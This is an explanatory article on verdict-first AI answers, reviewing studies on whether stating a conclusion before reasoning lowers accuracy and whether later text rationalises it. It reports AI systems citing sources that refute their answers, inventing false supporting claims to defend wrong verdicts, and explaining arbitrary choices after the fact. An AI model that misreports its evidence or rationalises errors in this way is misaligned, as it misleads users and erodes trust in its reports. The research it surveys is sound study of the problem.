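# Verdict-first AI answers and contradictions between conclusions and cited evidence

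## Verdict-first answers and the argument against them

Many AI answers are verdict-first, meaning that the verdict, the word or sentence that states the conclusion, comes before the reasons and sources. For example, a chatbot or search assistant replies "Yes", "No" or "There is no record of this", then gives its reasons and links to its sources. Sometimes the sources contradict the verdict. One proposed explanation is that having to write the conclusion first makes a model more likely to get it wrong, and the model then justifies the wrong conclusion.

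In April 2026, The New York Times reported a clear case of an AI answer contradicting its cited source, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of the results page, answered that there was no record of his induction. It linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees since 1998.

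The same article describes Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Directly beneath it, Punwasi found a Daily Mail article with Hogan's death in the headline. This example is slightly weaker because the Times reported only that the Daily Mail article appeared on the same page, not that the AI Overview had cited it. But both verdicts assert an absence, and a single line in a source is enough to refute such a claim.

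Two anecdotes show little more than that such answers occur. Google's system may generate a new response to each query, so repeating a query seconds later can produce a different answer. How often these answers occur is a separate question from why they occur, but the startup Oumi, which tested AI Overviews for the Times, found that even among accurate answers, most linked to pages that did not fully support them.

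### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in everything that precedes the gap to be filled: the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has already written. From this it computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, give the rule as

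$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token in position $i$, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $L$ is the length of the text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, and they include nearly all the chatbots in wide use.

Under this rule, the verdict can depend on the written reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. Let $x_Q$ be the question, $x_R$ the reasoning and $x_A$ the verdict. If the reasoning comes first, the model draws its verdict from $p(x_A \mid x_Q, x_R)$. If the verdict comes first, the model draws it from $p(x_A \mid x_Q)$, then draws the reasoning from $p(x_R \mid x_Q, x_A)$. Yu and colleagues describe the second case as premature commitment, because the model fixes its verdict before the computation or reading that should determine it.

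The formula alone does not make an early verdict worse. A perfect predictor would in effect weigh every line of reasoning it might write, so its verdicts would be equally good before or after the reasoning. Real models do limited computation per token, which may not be enough for a hard question. An autoregressive model also cannot delete a verdict it has written and can only correct it later in the answer.

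The constraint does not hold for masked diffusion language models. Such a model starts from a sequence of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and blanks out the rest for another round. It can therefore finalize the reasoning in the middle of a page before the verdict at the top.

Autoregressive models get around the problem differently, by first writing reasoning that the user does not see in full. This hidden reasoning, which developers also call "thinking" or a hidden chain of thought, consists of ordinary tokens that the model can draw on when it writes the visible reply. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the company's current models, but this does not mean they think before every reply. The amount of thinking depends on an effort setting and the difficulty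 of the query, and most of the models answer easy queries directly. At high effort and above, however, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply.

Users see little of this text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* states that developers receive that earlier model's thinking only as a summary, and that prompts asking the model to transcribe its reasoning into the reply can trigger a refusal. The amount of hidden reasoning is also partly a commercial choice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that in January 2026 the company shortened the standard and light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users prefer faster responses.

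### Retrieved documents and what a citation promises

A model that answers from memory relies only on its training. A retrieval-grounded system first turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches matching documents or passages, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer token by token, as it would without retrieval. Either the model writes citation markers as it generates the answer, or surrounding software attaches links to the finished text. Google's AI Overviews are retrieval-grounded because the system draws on the search engine before it generates a response.

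The links in a verdict-first answer may appear under the verdict, but the retrieved text was in the model's input from the start, so the verdict comes "before the evidence" only in the order of the written answer. In the notation above, the model draws its verdict from $p(x_A \mid x_Q, x_D)$, where $x_D$ is the retrieved text. A verdict-first answer lacks a written step between the documents and the verdict, such as a quotation of the relevant line or a remark on what it implies. The Times did not report how much of the Hall of Fame's website Google's system had passed to the model in the Yo-Yo Ma case, so the model may have had the list of inductees in its input, or only a fragment without Ma's name.

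A reader who sees a link after a claim will normally assume that the page supports the claim (citation correctness). Many readers will also assume that the model got the claim from that page (citation faithfulness). A citation can be correct without being faithful, because a model may answer from memory and then attach a page that happens to support the answer.

Failures of correctness differ in severity. The cited source may contradict a claim, as with Yo-Yo Ma, or it may leave the claim unsupported, neither confirming nor contradicting it. Another example in the Miami Herald shows that these categories can be hard to apply. Google's AI Overview said the Bob Marley museum in Kingston opened in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. One link led to a Facebook page with photographs of a visit but no opening date, which leaves the claim unsupported. Another led to a Wikipedia page that gave both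 years, so it both supported and contradicted the claim.

### Display order, generation order and the decision point

Arguments about verdict-first answers often confuse display order, the order in which the reader sees the parts of an answer, with generation order, the order in which the model produces them. The two differ when the model uses hidden reasoning, because it may produce several pages of text that the reader never sees before it produces the sentence at the top of the screen.

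The decision point is the moment after which the model's eventual answer no longer changes. It need not coincide with the writing of the verdict. The model's internal computation might settle the answer before it has written a word of reasoning, in which case the reasoning is for show even when it comes first. The decision point can also fall after a verdict is on the page. OpenAI (2025) gives an invented example in its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave: a reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, breaks off with "Wait, no" and ends with Canberra. (OpenAI grades this as a reply with minor issues.)

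Two alternatives to the verdict-first format also need to be distinguished. In a reasoning-first format, the model writes its reasoning before the verdict. In an evidence-first format, it quotes passages from sources before the verdict, and need not include any reasoning. Asked about Yo-Yo Ma, a reasoning-first model might write that the Hall of Fame honours eminent classical musicians, that Ma is certainly one, and that it recalls no induction, all without consulting the list. An evidence-first model would have to copy out the line with Ma's name, or fail to find one, before it answered.

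| Arrangement | Order in which the model generates the parts | Order in which the reader sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-first, no hidden reasoning | Verdict, then reasons and sources | The same |
| Verdict-first, with hidden reasoning | Hidden reasoning, verdict, reasons and sources | Verdict, then reasons and sources |
| Reasoning-first | Reasoning, then verdict | The same |
| Evidence-first | Quotations, then verdict | The same |

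Evidence-first prompting is already standard advice for some tasks. For work on long documents, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts first, saying this helps it ignore irrelevant content. In the sample prompt, Claude receives a patient's symptoms, records and appointment history. It must first quote the passages relevant to a diagnosis and then, "based on these quotes", give the information that would help a doctor.

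### Why answers lead with the verdict

Putting the verdict first predates AI. Business writers have long learned to state the conclusion before the supporting arguments because this is convenient for the reader. Someone who wants to know whether a shop is open on Sunday does not want to read about its history first. The rule is best known from Barbara Minto's Pyramid Principle, which Yu and colleagues cite as one of two practical pressures that push models to answer before they reason.

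Their other example is the fixed output schema. Software that passes a model's output to another program usually needs it in a set format, often JSON, with named fields in a fixed order. Anthropic promotes its version, structured outputs, for uses such as data extraction, where downstream systems depend on consistent formats. A fact-checking tool might require fields named "verdict", "explanation" and "sources", in that order. An autoregressive model that fills them in that order writes the verdict first, however hard the question is. Schemas don't require this order, and a developer could put the explanation first instead.

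AI developers have also explicitly asked for direct answers. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to answer a question directly rather than with a list of facts, and to follow the answer with a rationale where appropriate. In its example, a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, and the approved reply gives an answer of about 100 followed by the assumptions behind it. A reply that reaches the same number after working through the estimate has "minor issues", because the thinking comes before the answer. A reply that opens with 1 million and then justifies it is a violation.

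OpenAI made an exception for challenging problems where a model could not generate hidden reasoning. In those cases, "the preference for a direct answer comes second to avoiding errors", and the ideal reply might look more like an inner monologue than a polished solution. OpenAI in effect concedes that answering first can make answers less accurate when no reasoning comes before them. This is a design judgement, and the document offers no experiment to support it.

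The passage is no longer a reliable guide to OpenAI's current policy. In August 2026, OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", which probably included this exception. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 retired most of the detailed style guidance, according to a copy of the announcement in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which aggregates software vendors' notices. The preference had already appeared in OpenAI's products. OpenAI said a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant made the model put the most important information upfront more reliably.

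Anthropic also recommends putting the conclusion first when reporting finished work. Its guide to Claude Fable 5 offers developers a sample instruction that begins "Lead with the outcome" and puts supporting detail and reasoning afterwards. The instruction concerns the first sentence the model writes "after finishing", so it applies to reporting a result the model has already reached. This advice seems fairly coherent with the advice to quote first from long documents, since the model would gather the evidence early and also give the reader the conclusion early. Whether the two are compatible depends on how much work the model does before the visible answer starts.

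### The argument in four premises

The case against verdict-first answers is usually made in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. A model that writes its verdict first chooses it without the reasoning or evidence that follows it in the answer.
2. Verdicts chosen in this way are wrong more often than verdicts that come after reasoning or evidence.
3. Once the verdict is on the page, the text that follows defends it instead of correcting it.
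4. This sequence is a main cause of answers whose conclusions contradict their cited sources.

The proposed conclusion is that evidence-first formats would reduce the problem.

If this explanation applies to the Yo-Yo Ma answer, the model opened with "no record" before it had written out anything from the Hall of Fame's list. It then kept the rest of the answer consistent with that wrong opening and linked to the list beside a claim that the list refutes.

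Each premise can be false independently of the others. Premise 1 is about generation order, so it is false of any answer in which the model worked through the evidence in hidden reasoning, even if the visible text opens with the verdict. Premise 2 is about accuracy, which experiments can test by asking the same questions in both orders. Premise 3 explains why an early mistake would persist to the end of the answer. The behaviour it describes is usually called post-hoc rationalization, which means writing reasons that justify a verdict but did not produce it. Some well-known AI answers seem to do the reverse, such as those that first denied that 2027 is next year, then counted the years and concluded that it is.

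Premise 4 is a much stronger claim than the other three. Even if answering first lowers accuracy in general, most contradictions between answers and their sources could arise elsewhere, such as in the search step or in how software attaches links.

The premises also don't guarantee the conclusion. Even if all four are true, an evidence-first format doesn't help when a model copies out the wrong passage and reasons faithfully from it. The format could also work even if answer order isn't what causes the errors, because making a model find the relevant line before it answers might prevent errors that have other causes.

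## Whether answering first lowers accuracy

If the first two premises are right, a model that answers the same questions in both formats should be wrong more often when it gives the verdict first. Researchers have run versions of this comparison on arithmetic, driving decisions, image classification and grading, with mixed results. Answering first can greatly reduce accuracy on arithmetic, but on several other tasks models did as well or slightly better when they answered first.

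### Why the order matters for real models

Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the verdict. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability of a verdict and its reasoning in two ways:

$$p(a \mid q)\,p(r \mid q, a) = p(a, r \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, r)$$

The left side describes a verdict-first answer and the right side a reasoning-first one. If a single coherent distribution lay behind both formats, the order would make no difference to how often each verdict came up. Adding up the right side over every line of reasoning the model might write gives

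$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, r)$$

so the probability of giving a verdict at once would equal the probability of reaching it through reasoning.

Real models are not coherent in this sense. Nothing in their design forces the two sides to agree, and the two formats need different instructions, so strictly speaking $q$ differs too. The left side is also harder to compute, because a model that answers at once has only a few tokens for work it could otherwise spread over hundreds. Written reasoning lets the model record intermediate results and use them in later steps.

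As a hypothetical example, suppose a problem takes three steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the model reasons first, it answers correctly $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time. If its immediate guess is right only 30% of the time, answering first lowers accuracy by 56 percentage points.

The advantage disappears with different numbers. If the immediate guess is right 90% of the time, writing out the same three steps lowers accuracy to 86%. If the problem takes 24 steps, reasoning first succeeds about 29% of the time, no better than guessing immediately, which succeeds 30% of the time. So the argument from limited computation supports premise 2 only when the written steps, taken together, are more reliable than the model's first guess.

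### Arithmetic

The largest accuracy losses appear in the January 2026 experiments of Yu and colleagues, which compared three models of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is autoregressive. LLaDA-8B-Instruct is a masked diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers built it from the weights of an autoregressive one. Each model answered questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and Math500 (harder competition problems) in both formats. The verdict-first prompt required the reply to open with the word "Answer:" and the number.

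Existing mathematics benchmarks have two drawbacks for this purpose. They don't separate sensitivity to order from plain lack of ability, and they make it hard to see which intermediate step failed. Yu and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark, ReasonOrderQA. Each of its 1,000 problems hides three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, most of it irrelevant filler, using sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula, which comes in four levels of difficulty:

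| Level | Formula | Range of each number | Share of problems | Average step at which LLaDA fixed its answer (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 1–20 | 24% | 10 |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 1–50 | 39% | 13 |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 1–100 | 26% | 63 |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 1–100 | 11% | 203 |

Qwen got 91.8% of these problems right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first, a relative drop of 68%. Answering first, it also scored only about 23% on GSM8K and 15% on Math500. Across the benchmarks, Yu and colleagues report largest relative drops of about 67% for Qwen, about 46% for Dream and 14% or less for LLaDA. The LLaDA figure is somewhat uncertain, because they give it as 4% or less in their conclusion, while LLaDA fell from 69.0% to 57.3% in their ReasonOrderQA results, a relative drop of 17%. By any of these figures, LLaDA lost far less accuracy than Qwen.

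This is good evidence for premise 2, since the model and the questions stayed the same and only the required format changed. It is less clear why reasoning first helped Qwen. In that format, the model had to list the hidden numbers, explain how it combined them, and then answer. The gain could come from copying out the relevant facts, doing the sum in writing, or both. The 29.4% also pools all four levels. The simple additions of level D1 make up 24% of the problems, so a model could score about that much by solving nearly all of those and little else.

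LLaDA resists the format because it can fix the parts it is most confident in first, wherever they stand on the page. Its confidence in the answer averaged about 0.99 on the easiest problems and 0.55 on the hardest, so on hard problems it tended to fix other parts of the text first and leave the answer until late. (The same freedom could let a diffusion model fix an answer before the reasoning displayed above it.)

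Yu and colleagues also forced LLaDA to fix its tokens from left to right. This is the paper's closest test of generation order alone, because the weights, questions and displayed format stay the same. Left-to-right generation lowered accuracy by 5 points when the reasoning came first (from 69.0% to 64.0%) and by about 10 points when the verdict came first (from 57.3% to 47.2%). Even then, LLaDA did much better than Qwen, perhaps because it still predicts the whole response at every step, including the reasoning it has not yet fixed.

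This resistance has limits. On the D2 problems, LLaDA estimated the answer to be about as easy as the lookup, so it often fixed the answer too early, and accuracy levelled off at about 55%. On the D4 problems, it got 1 of 109 right in the verdict-first format, because the sums were too hard for it in any order. Longer outputs also weakened the resistance. Dream's larger losses suggest that a diffusion model can inherit sensitivity to order from the autoregressive model it came from.

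Qwen scored 91.8% on arithmetic when it reasoned first, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, reached at most 74.7% in any setting tried. A developer who can choose the format would do better to keep Qwen and move the verdict to the end.

### Two tests with trick questions

In 2024, many chatbots said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that the wrong replies always gave the answer in the first sentence. In one example, Claude got the comparison right when asked normally and wrong when told to answer before explaining. Xie also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 30 questions both answer-first and explanation-first, and the two verdicts contradicted each other on seven of them. At least one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The models are also long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

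*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a single question, in which someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Given a ten-line prompt with instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. Jo then placed the same four-step method inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo's settings switched off the model's hidden reasoning.

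Jo attributes the collapse to instructions that made the model state its conclusion before reasoning, and gives an example from a separate manual test. The reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. If such replies were typical, they would come close to demonstrating premise 2.

There are reasons to doubt that answering first lowered accuracy. The long prompt differed from the short one in much more than order. It gave the model the role of a job candidate, asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, and added many rules about numbers and examples. Jo mainly blames the instruction "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which doesn't clearly ask for a verdict at the top. Jo also quotes a "Point first" instruction, but the full prompt in the appendix doesn't contain that phrase.

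The trial results don't fit the explanation very well either. Jo counted how many replies mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 did, so in those trials the model didn't commit to "walk" and then reason its way to the truth. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it, and two of those also counted as correct, so at most five of the 20 could resemble the "Short answer: Walk" example. The study shows that a method that works in a short prompt can fail in a long one, but not how much of the failure came from answering first. A single question also provides little evidence about others.

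### Tasks where answering first did no harm

Driving decisions gave the opposite result to arithmetic. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto studied models that choose an action based on camera images. In one task, the model had to find its way around an underground car park using signs and floor arrows, deciding, for example, to turn right for the exit. The researchers trained one version to reason before deciding (think-then-act) and another to decide before explaining (decide-then-explain).

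The verdict-first version did better. It scored 74.50% on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and mistaken decisions, compared with 72.14% for the reasoning-first version and 73.49% for a version trained without written reasoning. Acting first also did best on 90 robot-arm tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf. The robot succeeded 69.2% of the time when it acted first, 67.1% when it reasoned first and 62.0% when its training included no reasoning.

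Lin and colleagues point out that these comparisons changed the training as well as the order of the output. The verdict-first version may have learned to read the images better because its training tied each decision directly to what the images showed. Its explanations also seem to have helped during training, since it beat the version without them. So the gain doesn't prove that answering first helps a model that has already been trained.

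Two of their other results are more useful here because the weights stayed fixed. The first comes from a hybrid version trained on an equal mixture of the two orders. It scored 74.04% when prompted to decide first and 71.71% when prompted to reason first. For the second, the researchers took two ready-made models that answer questions about videos and changed only the order that the prompt asked for:

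| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMVU (video questions needing subject knowledge) | 61.59% | 63.84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VSI-Bench (distances and positions) | 32.41% | 35.26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoMME (general video questions) | 50.93% | 54.51% |
| Video-R1 | MMVU | 59.20% | 63.04% |
| Video-R1 | VSI-Bench | 29.75% | 30.84% |
| Video-R1 | VideoMME | 51.00% | 55.07% |

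Answering first scored higher in all six comparisons, by 1 to 4 points. Even Video-R1, whose developers had used reinforcement learning specifically to improve its step-by-step reasoning, did better when it answered first.

The likely explanation is that bad reasoning can spoil a verdict that would otherwise be correct. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing the driving model's reasoning with a fixed text that always concluded "turn right". F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they instead kept the model's own scene descriptions and changed only the directions, such as "left" to "right", F1 fell to 16.80%. The camera image still contained what the model needed in both tests, but the verdict mostly followed the written text. This supports the assumption behind premise 1, that a verdict can depend heavily on reasoning that comes before it.

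The effect of reasoning first depended on the model's skill, much as in the invented example above. It raised F1 from 63.73% to 68.89% for the least trained version of the driving model, compared with no reasoning, but lowered F1 by a little over one point for the two better-trained versions. Training the best version on shorter explanations without irrelevant details raised its reasoning-first score to 73.85%, slightly above the version without reasoning but still below the verdict-first one.

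Answering first also saves time when a model drives a car. The decisions took about 3 tokens and the explanations about 130, so a system that needs only the decision can stop generating roughly 44 times sooner.

Software developers face the same choice when they order the fields in an output schema. A blog post, *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, describes a small test on four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their "mini" versions). The models classified paintings by style, using a schema with an "answer" field either before or after a "reasoning" field. The order made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 scored 52.3% with the answer first and 50.4% with it second, while GPT-4o scored 49.6% and 51.0%. The gaps for the two smaller models were under half a percentage point.

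The post also describes a task that seemed to need more reasoning. After identifying the style, the model had to take its number in the list of styles, add two, and pick the string with that many letters. GPT-4.1-mini did better with the reasoning first (10.2% against 3.9%), and GPT-4o-mini did too, by a smaller margin. The two larger models did equally well in both orders or slightly better with the answer first. But there were 30 strings to choose from, so picking at random would score about 3%. All four models mostly failed in both orders, and I would not read much into the differences between them, as the post reports no margins of error. The result on the easier task is more informative. A model either recognises a style or doesn't, and writing out its reasoning may not help much.

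In programming, putting the answer first has even improved performance. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, reports on models trained on examples that contained both a program and the reasoning behind it. Putting the program before the reasoning improved performance by 9.86% in relative terms. Like the result for the driving models, this one concerns the order within the training examples. It doesn't show that an existing model will write better code if a user asks for the code first. A program is also very different from a one-word verdict, because it can run to hundreds of tokens and sets out the steps of a solution in order. A model that writes code first therefore still works through much of the problem as it writes.

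### AI systems used as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. These AI judges are a convenient way to test whether answering first lowers accuracy, because the verdict is a score or a label and developers can ask for the explanation before or after it. The usual advice has been to ask for the explanation first.

The early evidence for that advice was thin. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average rating of 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although its reasons were similar in both cases. Putting the reasons first also raised the scores from two other models, but not from the newest of the four. The gap shrank when the researchers removed some special rules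 from the prompt, including one that told the model to give priority to the number of issues. A model that has just listed the issues may count more of them. The researchers did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the study does not show which order is more accurate.

Two studies from 2026 do compare judges with a standard, and both favour giving the verdict first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-32B-IT, to score short texts. It adapted a prompt that asked for an explanation and then a score, but found that the scores agreed better with human annotations when the prompt asked for the score first. This order also saved money because the model could be stopped after the score, which took about 10 tokens per judgement instead of 150.

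Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They had two models, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, judge whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion, such as mentioning a particular risk. Each model gave a verdict of true or false, with a critique before it, a critique after it, or no critique.

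Giving the verdict before the critique produced the most accurate judgements in five of eight settings. It made the AI judges more lenient, so they accepted more of the answers that met a criterion but also more that didn't. Accuracy here means agreement with a majority vote of three stronger models, not with human experts. In seven of eight settings, the critiques also matched the verdicts more often when the critique came second. This could reflect clearer judgement, or a critique may just be easier to fit to a verdict that has already been written.

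Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train other models. Verdict-then-critique produced the best trained model, or tied for the best, in 12 of 16 settings. The gain was mostly with the smaller judge, where this order was best or tied in all eight settings and beat critique-then-verdict by up to 4.4 points. With gpt-oss-20b, it was best or tied in only four of eight, and neither order led the other by more than 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it, which is much like the explanation for the driving models.

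In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SAGE, a test suite that checks whether an LLM judge's preferences are consistent, for example when the two answers it is comparing swap places. In one experiment, they told 13 judges to give a verdict with no explanation. On the harder comparisons, this reduced inconsistency by about 25% for DeepSeek-V3 and increased it by about 57% for Qwen3-30B. The experiment doesn't directly test whether answering first lowers accuracy, because it measured consistency and neither condition put an explanation after the verdict.

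Asking a model to explain its verdict can influence the verdict even when the explanation comes afterward. An autoregressive model can't draw on text it has not yet written, but the request for an explanation is in the prompt from the start. In training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, verdicts alone gave the best result in only three of 16 settings. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with one version of GPT-3.5, whose average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.66 when the prompt also asked for reasons after the score.

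### Models that reason before they reply

Most of these experiments used models that did not reason before the visible answer, or had that ability switched off. None tested a current leading model with its hidden reasoning on. Such a model works through the problem before its visible reply, so putting the verdict first should lower its accuracy little or not at all. The 68% drop measured with Qwen2.5-7B does not show how such a model would perform.

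The small differences with gpt-oss-20b are consistent with this, since the model normally reasons before it replies. But it is also a stronger judge than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would ask one current model the same questions with hidden reasoning on and off, and with the verdict placed before and after the visible reasoning. If limited computation is the cause, the order should matter a lot for hard questions with hidden reasoning off and very little with it on.

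Hidden reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because current models often skip it for questions they treat as easy. Such questions usually need little reasoning, but the car wash problem shows that a question can be harder than it looks.

### Where the loss is real

Premise 2, that answering first lowers accuracy, holds for autoregressive models that answer without hidden reasoning when the question takes several steps, each depending on the last. The evidence is strongest for arithmetic and for models of around 7 billion parameters. The premise probably also holds for larger models on problems that are hard for them, but how much accuracy they lose is uncertain. It is false as a general rule about AI answers. Models often did slightly better answering first when recognising what was in a video or grading a short text, and the order hardly mattered when classifying paintings.

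Answering first is more likely to cause errors when checking a source requires reasoning than when it requires only a simple lookup. Finding Yo-Yo Ma's name in a retrieved list of inductees is a single lookup and has little in common with multiplying three numbers. In the ReasonOrderQA experiments, finding the hidden numbers was the easier part of the task for LLaDA. With short outputs, its internal predictions contained nearly all of them within 4 to 11 steps, even on problems whose sums it almost never got right. Deciding which of two conflicting opening dates for a museum is correct, or calculating someone's age from two documents, takes more work than finding a name in a list.

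## Whether the text after a verdict defends it

The text after a wrong verdict can defend it, contradict it without acknowledging the conflict, or openly retract it. The answer can also end without doing any of these, which leaves the mistake in place. Premise 3, that the text defends a wrong verdict instead of correcting it, therefore describes only one of the possibilities.

In January 2026, several AI products wrongly answered no to the question "is 2027 next year?" Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, describes how Google's AI Overview defended its answer by claiming that the current year was 2026, next year was 2028, and the year after that was 2027. It listed several sources for this. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, also said no, but then wrote "Wait — sorry" and changed its answer to yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no, then contradicted itself by giving the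 date as January 15, 2026, and concluding that next year would be 2027. It then retracted its original answer.

In another reply, the AI Overview said that 2027 was not next year because the current year was 2025. We can't tell from the reply whether the wrong date caused the wrong verdict or the model produced the date to fit the verdict.

### Hallucination snowballing

The usual name for a model's defence of its early mistakes, "snowballing", comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it snowballs when the model makes further false statements to stay consistent with it. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which are long out of date, but the study's design still shapes how people discuss the problem.

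They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three types:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (always yes)
- whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college (always no)
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights (always no)

GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time. Whenever the verdict was wrong, the rest of the reply defended it. For example, one GPT-4 reply stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about the supporting claim alone in a new session, and GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

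| Task | Model | Wrong verdicts out of 500 | Wrong answers whose false claim the model recognised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 (37%) |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 (64%) |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 (97%) |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94%) |

Zhang and colleagues report an average recognition rate across the three tasks of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (The ChatGPT average is slightly too high because the paper miscalculates 98 out of 153 as 68.6%.) Many of the false claims therefore did not come from a simple lack of knowledge.

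It is less clear that the verdict caused these false claims. Both models made far fewer mistakes when "Let's think step by step" was added to the prompt, but the remaining mistakes looked much the same. GPT-4 still got 37 prime-number questions and 21 flight questions wrong, and in 55 of those 58 cases it recognised the false claim when asked about it separately. A false step in the middle of the reasoning can evidently have the same effect as a false verdict at the start.

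The follow-up questions were also easier than the originals, since checking whether 13 divides a number takes less work than deciding whether the number is prime. For the prime numbers, the right answer to the follow-up questions was no, so a model inclined to say no would have appeared to recognise its mistakes. Most importantly, each task had only one correct verdict, and the researchers never put the opposite verdict in the model's reply to see whether the explanation changed.

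### Changing the verdict

That last test matters because correct answers also agree with their explanations. A model that says a shop is open on Sunday and then lists its Sunday hours may have taken both from the same web page. To find out whether the verdict shapes the explanation, an experimenter has to keep the question fixed and change or remove the verdict. If $s$ means that the explanation supports "yes", the effect of the verdict is

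$$\Delta = P(s \mid q, \text{yes}) - P(s \mid q, \text{no})$$

where the experimenter chooses the verdict and the model writes the rest. A value of 0 means that the explanation ignores the verdict, and a value of 1 means that it follows the verdict completely. Simply counting how often answers agree with their explanations can't reveal this value. A model that always says yes and always explains why would show perfect agreement whatever Δ was.

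*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) comes close to this test. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same transcript up to that point, and so the same internal state, yet the model's later answers were spread across the ten options, so it had not yet made a particular choice. Once the model named an option, its later preference matched that option in about 99% of runs, and its explanation fitted whichever option it had named. The model therefore could not have been reporting an earlier reason for that particular choice. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice and a reason into the model's input beforehand, the model gave that reason.

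This is strong evidence that models can rationalise a choice after making it. But factual questions are a harder test, because the choice here was arbitrary and nothing in the question could count against it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions with right answers. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave a final answer. In the second round, it saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. Some prompts also included made-up advice attributed to another model.

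The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. When the advice recommended the other latitude, it switched 39.2% of the time with its first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this gave the model no new information about the city.

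The model was not just copying the answer it saw. On a much easier task, picking the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own visible answers, which were correct. An existing verdict seems to bias the model toward keeping it, but clear evidence can outweigh that bias.

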